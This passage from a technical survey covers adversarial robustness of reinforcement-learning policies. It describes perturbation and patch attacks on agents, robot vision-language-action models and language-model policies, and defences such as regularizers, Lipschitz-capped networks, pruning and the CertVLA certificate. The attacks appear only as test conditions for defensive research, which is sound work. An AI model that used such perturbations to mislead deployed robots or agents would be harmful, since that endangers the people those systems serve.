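Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells, and its position reading can be wrong by one cell. A reading of 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. After it moves one cell to the right, it must be in cell 5, 6 or 7. If the next reading is 8, the robot must be in cell 7, 8 or 9. Only cell 7 fits both readings, so the robot can work out its exact position even though both readings were wrong. An adversary that wants to keep the position uncertain has to choose readings that leave more than one cell possible, which leaves it fewer harmful readings to choose from.

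The original method uses this worst-case reasoning twice, when it learns the Q-function and when it chooses actions after training. To see which use matters, Venkatesh and colleagues trained a second version that collects its data with the worst-case rule but learns an ordinary Q-function. They tested both Q-functions with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary rule of taking the best action for the observed state. They ran these tests on a grid world, a continuous version of the same grid and a pole-balancing task, and trained attackers against each agent.

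Most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule at test time. Learning with worst-case values added a smaller gain in the grid world and no measurable gain in the continuous version. The agent with the ordinary Q-function and test rule did about as well under attack as standard Q-learning, even though it had trained on attacked observations. A Q-function can be accurate for every true state and still lead to a bad action when the agent looks up values for the wrong state.

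The protection therefore requires extra computation at every decision, because the agent has to update and search its set of possible states. In the continuous tasks, the agent checks only 9 or 16 points in the set, so it can miss a worse state between them. The rule can also be too cautious when nobody is attacking. In the grid world, the set rarely shrinks to a single state, so the agent keeps guarding against errors that never occur.

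The agent also needs a model of how its actions change the state, and an upper limit on the observation error. If an error exceeds the limit, the agent may exclude the true state from its set of possible states. Venkatesh and colleagues leave out image changes like those of SHIFT because an image without the pedestrian lies outside the ball of permitted errors around the true image.

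## Training policies to be less sensitive

The TV bound on the cost gap gives a reason to make policies less sensitive, although low sensitivity alone does not make a policy good. The two main ways to reduce sensitivity are to add a term to the training objective that penalizes changes in the action distribution, and to build the network so that its output cannot change quickly with its input, whatever weights it learns.

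### Divergence regularizers

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty, or regularizer, to three standard training algorithms. Training then minimises

$$\text{ordinary loss} + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big),$$

where $s$ runs over states from recent episodes and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The TV bound uses the largest distance over all states. A sum over sampled states is easier to optimise, but it ignores states that the agent has not visited.

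The distance $D$ depends on the kind of policy. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is the KL divergence, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big).$$

For a deterministic policy, they imagine Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on the action and penalise the approximate TV:

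$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat{s})\|_2.$$

The $\pi$ under the square root is the mathematical constant. Training can omit the noise because $\sigma$ only rescales $\kappa$. The Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the shift, while the deterministic penalty grows with the shift itself, so the Gaussian one penalizes small shifts less.

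A Q-learning agent takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, $a^*(s)$. Its TV is always 0 or 1, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so the penalty uses the estimated costs instead:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \ne a^*(s)} \big[Q(\hat{s},a^*(s)) - Q(\hat{s},a)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

The expression in square brackets is positive if the perturbed observation gives some other action a lower estimated cost than $a^*(s)$. Once $a^*(s)$ has the lowest estimated cost by at least a small margin $c$ at every permitted observation, the penalty no longer affects training.

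Computing each penalty requires searching for the worst observation, which Zhang and colleagues did with either noisy gradient ascent or convex relaxation. With relaxation, training penalises an upper bound on the change.

Shen and colleagues proposed a very similar penalty in the same year. Wu and colleagues write it as the average over visited states of $\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}))$. In their own experiments, they used the L1 distance as $D$ for discrete actions and the Euclidean distance for deterministic continuous ones. They updated the network that searches for the worst observation five times for each policy update.

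### What the regularizer achieved

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' average episode rewards for Gaussian policies. "Attacked" means under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 734 |
| Hopper | Regularized, gradient search | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Hopper | Regularized, relaxation | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,619 | 914 |
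| Walker2d | Regularized, gradient search | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Walker2d | Regularized, relaxation | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Regularized, gradient search | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid | Regularized, relaxation | 6,401 | 4,690 |

The best regularized Humanoid agent lost 8% of its reward under attack, while the ordinary one lost 83%. The regularized Hopper agent still lost more than half of its reward. Training results in these tasks vary a lot by chance, so Zhang and colleagues repeated training at least 15 times per robot. Most regularized agents did better under attack than most ordinary ones.

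They also tried attacking the agent during training. With attacks at half of the training steps, the Humanoid agent scored 234 on clean inputs and the Hopper agent scored 174, so neither learned to walk properly.

Later attacks did more damage. Li, Lv and colleagues (*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, 2025) trained 17 agents per method and added two attackers that learn by reinforcement learning, one of them the director and actor. A regularized Walker2d agent scored 2,775 under the strongest of the older attacks but only 997 under the director and actor. An ordinary agent scored 336. The regularizer still helped on all four robots they tested. They did not test Humanoid, so the figure of 6,074 does not show how that agent would do against a learned attacker.

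### Networks with a capped Lipschitz constant

A regularizer reduces sensitivity at the states and budgets used in training, while an architecture can limit it everywhere. If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Multiplying both the input and the output by $\sqrt{L}$ then gives a network with a constant of at most $L$.

Barbara and colleagues compared four kinds of layer with this property, using Euclidean length:

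- Spectral normalization divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm.
- An almost orthogonal layer rescales the columns of a matrix $A$, dividing column $i$ by $\sqrt{\sum_j |A^\top A|_{ij}}$. (The paper prints a multiplication, which would not cap the constant.)
- A Cayley layer uses $W = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ with $A = P - P^\top$ for a freely trainable $P$. This makes $W$ orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every input.
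- A Sandwich layer includes the nonlinear function $\phi$ in the calculation: $g(x) = \sqrt{2}A^\top \Psi\,\phi(\sqrt{2}\Psi^{-1}Bx + b)$, with $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$ and $\Psi$ a positive diagonal matrix. Its individual matrices may stretch some inputs, as long as the layer as a whole does not.

Spectral normalization prevents each layer from stretching its input in any direction, but the layer may still shrink it in most directions. If each of five layers halves a change in a typical direction, only about 3% of the change remains at the end, and the network is far smoother than the cap requires.

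Barbara and colleagues trained each kind on Pong and used gradient search to find a lower bound on its true constant. The last column gives the size of the smallest attack that made the agent lose on average, measured by Euclidean norm in the paper's units.

| Network | Cap | Measured constant | Clean score | Attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | – |
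| Almost orthogonal | 10 | 3.0 | −16.9 | – |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 43 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

With a cap of 10, the Sandwich network plays almost as well as the unconstrained one and withstands attacks ten times as large. It also withstands attacks about five times as large when the limit applies to each pixel, and about twice as much random noise.

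The two networks with a cap of 100 have nearly the same measured Lipschitz constant, but beating the Sandwich network takes an attack twice as large. The spectrally normalized network is hardly more robust than the unconstrained one, even though its constant is 17 times smaller. It plays worse without any attack, so an attacker doesn't have to degrade its play as much to beat it.

A cap can also be too low for any architecture to perform well. On a pendulum swing-up task, a Sandwich network with a cap of 4 scored −157 with clean inputs, against −153 for an unconstrained network. It also kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of 0.1 seconds, which the unconstrained network failed to do. A cap of 3 harmed performance, probably because such a smooth network cannot represent the sharp switches of the best policy.

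### From the network's constant to the policy's

These caps apply to the network's output, which is not always the action. If an agent takes the highest-scoring action, capping the network's Lipschitz constant does not by itself restrict the policy. Dividing every score by 100 also divides the constant by 100 but changes no decisions. The relevant quantity is the gap between the two highest scores relative to the constant.

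For a softmax policy, the cap restricts the probabilities, which can force the agent to act more randomly. Suppose two states are one unit apart, and a good agent should choose "left" 99% of the time in one and 1% of the time in the other. The log-odds then have to change by 9.2. With two logits and a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of $L$, the log-odds can change by at most $\sqrt{2}L$, so $L$ must be at least 6.5.

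If the network outputs a continuous action directly, the two constants differ only in the norm used. Wu and colleagues convert the network's largest-coordinate constant to a Euclidean one by multiplying it by the number of action coordinates, $m$. A factor of $\sqrt{m}$ is enough. For Humanoid's 17 coordinates, that is about 4 instead of 17.

Nie and colleagues deal with the problem of scores by fixing the constant at 1 and training for a large gap. Their method, SortRL, measures changes by the largest coordinate, which suits attacks that limit each pixel. Each unit $k$ of a layer computes

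$$x_k' = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{sort}\big(|x + b_k|\big)_i, \qquad w_i = (1-\rho)\rho^{i-1},$$

where $x$ is the previous layer's output, $b_k$ a trainable vector, $\rho$ a fixed number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the sorting runs from largest to smallest. If no coordinate of $x$ changes by more than $\epsilon$, adding $b_k$ preserves this, and so does taking absolute values. Sorting preserves it too, because the $i$-th largest of a list of numbers cannot move by more than $\epsilon$ if none of them does. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1, so the output also moves by at most $\epsilon$.

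For instance, with $\rho = 0.5$, $b_k = 0$ and inputs 0.2 and −0.5, the sorted absolute values are 0.5 and 0.2, and the output is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$. Changing each input by 0.1, to 0.3 and −0.6, raises the output by 0.075 to 0.375.

Such networks are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning because each layer's outputs are never negative. Correcting for this requires their average, which shifts as the agent visits new states. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary agent first, then train the SortRL network to copy its decisions on a fixed set of 50,000 to 100,000 states. A second loss term widens the gap between the network's top two scores wherever its decision matches the agent's and the gap is still below a threshold. The weight on copying falls during training, which shifts the emphasis from accuracy to robustness.

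They compared the result with Zhang and colleagues' regularized Q-learning agents on four Atari games, using a ten-step gradient attack with a limit on how much each pixel could change.

| Game | Agent | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | Regularized | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | SortRL | 33.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
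| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | Regularized | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 |
| Pong | Ordinary | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| Pong | Regularized | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong | SortRL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | Regularized | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
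| BankHeist | SortRL | 1,324 | 1,326 | 1,315 | 1,318 |

Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 1/255 in their own Atari experiments. The regularizer works well in all four games at that level but fails in Pong and RoadRunner at 5/255. SortRL performs well at every level, and Nie and colleagues could certify more than 99.6% of its actions in each game at 1/255. The evidence at 5/255 comes from attacks designed to change the action regardless of its consequences, so a stronger attack might reduce performance more.

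### Behaviour cloning

Wu and colleagues applied a cap to behaviour cloning. They rescale each layer's weight matrix so that its largest row sum of absolute weights equals a trainable positive number $u_i$. The product of these numbers bounds the network's constant. The training loss includes

$$\lambda \max\Big(\prod_i u_i - L,\ 0\Big),$$

which pushes the product down to a chosen level $L$ and then has no further effect.

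They recorded 100 expert episodes per task and trained each method four times. They tested six noise levels, from 0.01 to 0.06 on the simulated robots and from 0.02 to 0.12 on pole balancing (CartPole). The attacks were random noise, the attack on estimated value, and a network trained to change the action as much as possible. Policies with a capped constant generally had higher worst-case rewards across the levels, and a lower cap generally meant a smaller drop from the clean reward. The table gives average rewards at one noise level per task, with the worst case over the three attacks.

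| Task and noise level | Cap $L$ | Plain cloning, clean / worst | Capped, clean / worst | Smoothness penalty, clean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 / 889 | 3,330 / 1,094 | 3,182 / 873 |
| Walker2d, 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 2,268 | 4,418 / 1,379 |
| Humanoid, 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 3,548 | 5,449 / 2,430 |
| CartPole, 0.10 | 10 | 483 / 186 | 473 / 207 | 440 / 177 |

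The cap reduced clean reward by at most about 2% and raised worst-case reward by 11% to 63%. The gains are uncertain because rewards varied widely between episodes. On Walker2d, for example, the capped policy's worst-case reward averaged 2,268, with a standard deviation of 1,689.

The caps for Hopper and Walker2d are also loose. Hopper's commands range from −1 to 1, and with a constant of 50, an error of 0.03 in each coordinate could move a command by up to 1.5, three quarters of the range. Humanoid's commands range from −0.4 to 0.4, and with a constant of 5, the same error could move a command by up to 0.15.

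The smoothness penalty of Shen and colleagues barely helped here. Wu and colleagues kept its weight at 0.1 throughout, whereas the reported caps vary by task, so tuning the penalty might have improved its results. None of the attackers learned from the long-term effects of their perturbations, and one that did could push the worst case lower for all three methods.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to save memory and computation. Pedley and colleagues argue that it can only help robustness, and their abstract states that "pruning never makes the policy less robust". Their theorem says something weaker. For a Gaussian or softmax policy, it bounds the cost gap by

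$$K\,c\,\tilde{L}\,\epsilon,$$

where $K$ is the constant from the TV bound, $c$ converts a change in the network's output into TV, and $\tilde{L}$ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. To compute $\tilde{L}$, they multiply one number per layer. This is either the square root of the sum of squared weights or the geometric mean of the largest absolute row sum and column sum, whichever is smaller. Setting a weight to zero cannot raise either, so it cannot raise the bound.

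Pruning can still raise the true constant. Suppose two hidden units both pass on a sensor reading, and the policy outputs the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, so the policy ignores the sensor and its cost gap is zero. If we prune the second unit's output weight, the output equals the reading, and an error of $\epsilon$ shifts the action by $\epsilon$. The true constant rises from 0 to 1, while $\tilde{L}$ falls from 2 to 1.41. Pruning can even raise a single layer's spectral norm. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, and replacing the −1 with 0 raises it to 1.62.

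The bound is also too large to be very informative about the networks in the experiments. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, so $c$ is about 4. For an error of length 0.075, the bound falls below the largest possible gap only if $\tilde{L}$ is below about 0.034, and a policy that smooth would hardly react to its observations.

Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that pruning does not necessarily lower their sharper local bound, and that training after a pruning step can enlarge the remaining weights. Their experiments prune gradually during training, so the theorem does not cover the final networks.

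They tested four pruning methods on three simulated robots, with five training runs each, and compared the results with an unpruned regularized agent. For each method, they report the pruning level with the best average of clean and attacked reward. At these levels, reward under the worst attack was higher than the unpruned agent's in 10 of 12 cases, by up to 66%. This is good evidence that moderate pruning often helps, although choosing the best level after seeing the results makes the gains look larger.

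The other two cases were on Walker2d. With one method, which removes the weights that seem least important to the current loss, clean reward rose by 20% and attacked reward fell by 6%, widening the gap between them. Pedley and colleagues also report that Walker2d's robustness collapses once more than half of the weights are removed. In the worst of the five training runs, attacked reward was below the unpruned baseline in 7 of 12 cases, and in one it was only 22% of the baseline. That figure is hard to reconcile with a claim that pruning cannot hurt, even though a worst run will often fall below an average.

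The best pruning level is also hard to predict. For Hopper, the main text reports 30% to 50%, but the appendix reports 85% or 90% for three of the four methods.

### The trade-off with clean performance

Robust training often lowers clean reward. Li and colleagues trained agents to maximise reward under the strongest adversary they could find, and on three of four robots these agents earned less than half the clean reward of ordinary agents.

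Li and colleagues argue that good robust policies exist but that training fails to find them. Their theory assumes the adversary can show only observations that have the same best action as the true state. Under that assumption, the best policy for clean observations is also the best under attack. But gradient methods stop improving a policy once no small change helps, and a strong adversary creates many points where this happens before training reaches the best policy.

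Suppose a policy depends on one number $\theta$, and its clean reward rises steadily from 50 at $\theta = 0$ to 100 at $\theta = 1$. The worst attack doesn't reduce the reward at either end, but the reduction grows steadily to 40 at $\theta = 0.5$ and then shrinks steadily. The attacked reward is therefore 50 at $\theta = 0$, 35 at $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 at $\theta = 1$. Ordinary training reaches $\theta = 1$ from any starting point, but training against the worst attack reaches it only from a start above 0.5 and otherwise ends at $\theta = 0$. If the adversary does half as much harm, the attacked reward rises all the way from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 1$, so training against it reaches $\theta = 1$ from any starting point.

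Li and colleagues found such traps in a problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution that they call "sticky".

BARPO trains the agent against the maximal action difference attack, which is a weaker adversary because it doesn't use the reward. The agent maximises its reward under these perturbations plus a weighted share of the ordinary objective on unperturbed inputs. Zhang and colleagues' regularizer uses the same kind of perturbed observation but penalises the change in the action distribution, whether or not that change affects the reward.

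The table gives clean reward and the lowest reward under six attacks, for the median agent of 17.

| Robot | Ordinary | Strongest adversary | Regularizer | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
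| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO had the highest reward under attack on every robot, even when the comparison included two other robust training methods, but its lead on Hopper is too small to mean much. Without an attack, its reward was 4% to 7% below that of ordinary training on HalfCheetah and Ant, slightly above it on one of the other two robots, and clearly above it on the other.

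These results support the claim that much of the lost clean reward comes from the difficulty of training. They support BARPO's use of a weaker adversary less clearly, because much of the recovery in clean reward comes from the clean objective. Adding that objective to training against the strongest adversary raised HalfCheetah's clean reward from 1,412 to 4,997, more than BARPO achieved. The weaker adversary mattered for robustness, since BARPO's reward under attack was nearly three times as high as with the strongest adversary.

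Some trade-off may also be unavoidable on these robots. The theory assumes that errors never change the best action, but the experiments allow errors of a fixed size in every state, and some of these probably do change it.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also weaken the adversary, but by a different amount in each state. If an agent has to cross a narrow bridge and an attack blinds it there, it never reaches the goal and has nothing to learn from. The same attack in an open field does little harm. They therefore choose the size of each attack so that an agent adapted to it could still earn at least

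$$\text{worst-case reward} + \alpha\,(\text{clean reward} - \text{worst-case reward}).$$

If the best possible reward from some state is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest attack, setting $\alpha = 0.3$ keeps a reward of 44 achievable. A learned network estimates the reward for each attack size. Agents trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ kept their attack-free performance and were robust to a wider range of attack sizes than agents trained with a fixed or random attack size.

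### When regularization raises clean reward

Robust training sometimes improves reward on unperturbed inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the regularizer raised this reward by 26% on Humanoid. For deterministic policies, it raised the reward from 1,487 to about 2,200 on Ant and from 1,870 to between 3,318 and 4,540 on Walker2d, but lowered it slightly on Hopper and a reaching task.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the gains came in tasks with relatively many input coordinates, which are harder to learn. But Walker2d has only 17 coordinates, compared with 11 for Hopper. Ant has 111, yet the regularizer did not improve its clean reward in Li and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian policies. The ordinary Ant agents in those experiments earned 5,381, compared with 1,487 for the deterministic ones. The regularizer may therefore help mainly where ordinary training goes badly.

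Nie and colleagues suggest that in most tasks, similar situations call for similar actions, and that ordinary networks are less smooth than they should be. If so, smoothing should help most in situations the agent has not seen before. SortRL scored higher than its ordinary teacher on new levels of two video games, with 7.33 against 6.65 on CoinRun and 4.65 against 4.22 on Jumper, but neither difference is more than about one and a half times its reported uncertainty.

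## Sensitivity of vision-language-action and language-model policies

Very large models now also act as policies. A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A language model answers questions or, when used as an agent, writes commands to operate software. Both map an observation to a distribution over actions, so the earlier definitions apply, but their actions are much longer than a steering angle or a button press.

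### Action chunks and texts

A VLA model usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) represents the chunk as an $H \times D$ matrix, with one row per time step and one column per coordinate of the robot's command. The robot executes the first $h$ rows, takes new images and asks the model for the next chunk. A single wrong observation therefore affects $h$ movements. Some VLA models compute one fixed chunk for each observation. For these, as for other deterministic policies with continuous actions, $W_1$ is more informative than TV.

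For a language model, the state is the prompt $x$ plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this description, in which the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

One can also treat the whole response as a single action. An agent's responses include tool calls, which are commands to other programs, and the results of these calls become part of the next state. If someone rewords the prompt $x$ as $x'$, the attacked policy draws each token from $\pi(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t})$, but the task is still the one in $x$.

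### Distances between texts

Small changes in token probabilities accumulate over a long response. Suppose a model repeatedly and independently chooses between two equally good words with probability 0.50 each, and a reworded prompt changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45. The TV distance between the two distributions is 0.05 for one choice, about 0.38 for 100 choices and about 0.89 for 1,000. None of these changes would matter to a reader, but someone who knew both distributions could usually tell from a long response which prompt the model received.

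TV also treats two phrasings of the same advice as entirely different actions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If one prompt always produces the first sentence and a reworded prompt always produces the second, the TV is 1, even though the patient gets the same treatment.

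$W_1$ can treat these sentences as close only if its ground distance measures differences in meaning. That distance usually comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead lets the user define a transport cost between tokens, and uses the resulting distance to keep a model close to its earlier version during training.

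The result is then only as good as the chosen distance. Rauba and colleagues assume that if people judge two pairs of texts equally similar, the distance between embeddings is the same for both pairs. Even if this assumption held, it would not be enough to bound a cost. "Transfer 100 dollars" and "transfer 1,000 dollars" are similar sentences, but an agent that confuses them does a lot of harm.

### Robot models under changed conditions

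LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many VLA models succeed at them in more than 95% of attempts. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one of seven factors at a time: the camera, the arm's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise or the layout of the objects. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far away or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They also used a language model to add irrelevant details to the instructions or replace an object's name with a description.

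The resulting benchmark has 10,030 variants, including 1,599 with a changed camera and 1,142 with changed lighting. In the standard procedure described in *DIVA* (2026), the model trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

The table gives success rates in per cent for four models. Fei and colleagues tested two of them. The results for w²VLA come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and those for ΔWAM come from *ΔWAM* (2026).

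| Model | Clean | Camera | Lighting | Layout | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 79.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 9.8 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 88.6 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 | 91.2 |

If a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, the cost gap equals the drop in success rate. For OpenVLA-OFT with a changed camera, the gap is about 0.41 averaged over the variants, so a worst-case camera position could cause a larger drop. In the layout column, moving an object changes the true state and therefore the right action, so the drop is not the effect of a wrong observation.

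Without a second camera on the robot's wrist, OpenVLA-OFT's success with a changed main camera falls from 56.4% to 10.4%. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes, which raised its success with a changed camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a changed starting position, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, whereas ΔWAM succeeds in 96.2% of those variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 60.8% for another recent model, ABot-M0, which scores 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO.

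Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that fewer successes remained than if the two changes had acted independently. Under independence, if one change leaves 80% of successes intact and another leaves 70%, the two together would leave 56%.

Some models do well with reworded instructions only because they ignore them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot often still went for the original object. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports a similar case, in which paraphrasing lowered success on single-arm tasks by 0.3% for a model called ACT and by 19% for π0.5. ACT's drop was probably so small because it does not use the instruction at all.

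Scores also depend on how the test rewords the instruction. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models with 97% to 99% success on the original wording fall to between 46% and 76% on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) finds that models rank differently under paraphrases than under visual changes, and advises against combining the two into one robustness score.

Few of these tests measure how much the actions change. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does. It compares the action chunks for an instruction and its paraphrase, using the chunk for a wrong task as a reference. Replacing one internal feature of the model removed 96.8% of the difference between the chunks and raised success from 60% to 96%, so the change in actions seems to have caused most of the failures, at least in this case.

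### CertVLA

All these results are averages over tested changes. CertVLA, from August 2026, gives a guarantee against every attack that replaces the pixels in one region of the camera image, provided the region fits inside a square of $P \times P$ pixels. A printed sticker on the table is an example. The region can contain anything, and it can move from one action chunk to the next.

The method relies on covering parts of the image. Certificates from smoothing add noise to dilute an attack, whereas a mask in the right place removes it completely. Nobody knows where the patch is, so CertVLA uses a grid of square masks with side $M$, each shifted by $s$ pixels from the last. Some mask covers the whole patch wherever it is, provided that

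$$P \le M - s + 1.$$

In the worst case, the patch starts $s-1$ pixels after the starting edge of one mask, just before the next mask begins, and the first mask must still cover the whole patch. With 75-pixel masks and a 38-pixel patch, the shift $s$ between masks can be at most 38 pixels.

Let $A_i$ be the model's action chunk when mask $i$ covers part of the image, and $A_{i,j}$ the chunk when masks $i$ and $j$ both do. CertVLA compares them with a normalized distance,

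$$d(A,B) = \operatorname*{average}_{t \le h,\ k \le D}\ \frac{|A_{tk}-B_{tk}|}{\max(m_k - B_{tk},\ B_{tk} - l_k)},$$

where the average runs over the executed rows $t$ and the coordinates $k$, and coordinate $k$ can take values from $l_k$ to $m_k$. The denominator is the distance from $B_{tk}$ to the farther end of that range. If a command runs from $-1$ to 1 and changes from 0.2 to 0.32, the difference of 0.12 is divided by 1.2, which gives 0.1. The division keeps a coordinate with a wide range from dominating.

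Even without an attack, a second mask changes the action, and some pairs of masks hide more of the scene than others. Lu and colleagues therefore calibrate the method on clean episodes in two stages:

1. For each pair of masks, they record $d(A_{i,j}, A_i)$ in one set of episodes and take the 95th percentile, $Q_{i,j}$. Dividing later distances by $Q_{i,j}$ makes the pairs comparable.
2. In a second set of episodes, they find the smallest threshold at which every action chunk has at least one mask $i$ that agrees with all second masks $j$. They sort these thresholds and choose $\tau$ so that a new clean episode fails the test with probability at most $\alpha$.

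With 99 episodes in the second stage, $\alpha = 0.05$ makes $\tau$ the 95th smallest threshold, and $\alpha = 0.5$ makes it the 50th. A smaller $\alpha$ leads to fewer rejected clean episodes but allows larger differences between actions.

At run time, CertVLA searches for a mask $i$ such that $d(A_{i,j}, A_i)$ is at most about $\tau Q_{i,j}$ for every $j$. If it finds one, the robot executes $A_i$. Otherwise the robot executes the most consistent candidate and the episode loses its certificate. With an 8 by 8 grid of masks, the search takes up to 4,160 predictions per chunk, although it stops checking a mask at the first $j$ that fails the bound.

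The guarantee holds because some mask $j^*$ covers the patch, so the image with masks $i$ and $j^*$ is the same with and without the attack. The robot's action passed the comparison with $A_{i,j^*}$, so it lies within the tolerance of an action the attacker could not influence. This holds for each chunk from whatever state the robot has reached, so it extends to a whole episode if every chunk passes.

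However, the reference action comes from an image with two holes in it and may itself be bad. In *LIBERO-MOR*, a benchmark from November 2026, covering part of the view did more harm than any other change, and models kept on average only 33% of their clean success. To conclude that the robot completes the task, Lu and colleagues have to assume that every episode with consistent actions succeeds. The method also doesn't protect against a moved camera or different lighting, which change the whole image.

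The table gives success rates with CertVLA under attack, averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks. "Certified" counts successful episodes in which every chunk passed. Lu and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on masked images.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Object texture: success | Object texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
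| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

The certified rates apply only to the attacks that Lu and colleagues ran. A different patch could make more chunks fail the test, and the episodes containing them would have no certificate. The rates also leave out episodes that passed the test but failed the task. A count of those episodes would show how often the extra assumption is false.

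These results use $\alpha = 0.5$, so if the calibration episodes are typical, only about half of clean episodes should pass. Yet OpenVLA-OFT passed in at least 94% of episodes under patch attack. The calibration episodes probably differed from the test episodes, which would weaken the guarantee about clean episodes but not the proof about patches.

On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without an attack, four of ten with an adversarial patch, and six of ten with the patch and CertVLA. Three of those six successes were certified. The difference between four and six successes in ten trials could easily be due to chance.

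### Testing a language model against its own randomness

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one answer before a change and one after it prove little. Rauba and colleagues' method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, compares samples in four steps:

1. Draw $k$ responses to the original prompt and $k$ to the changed one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original responses, and of every pair with one response from each prompt.
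3. Measure how much these two collections of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle all $2k$ responses into two random groups many times and repeat the measurement. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

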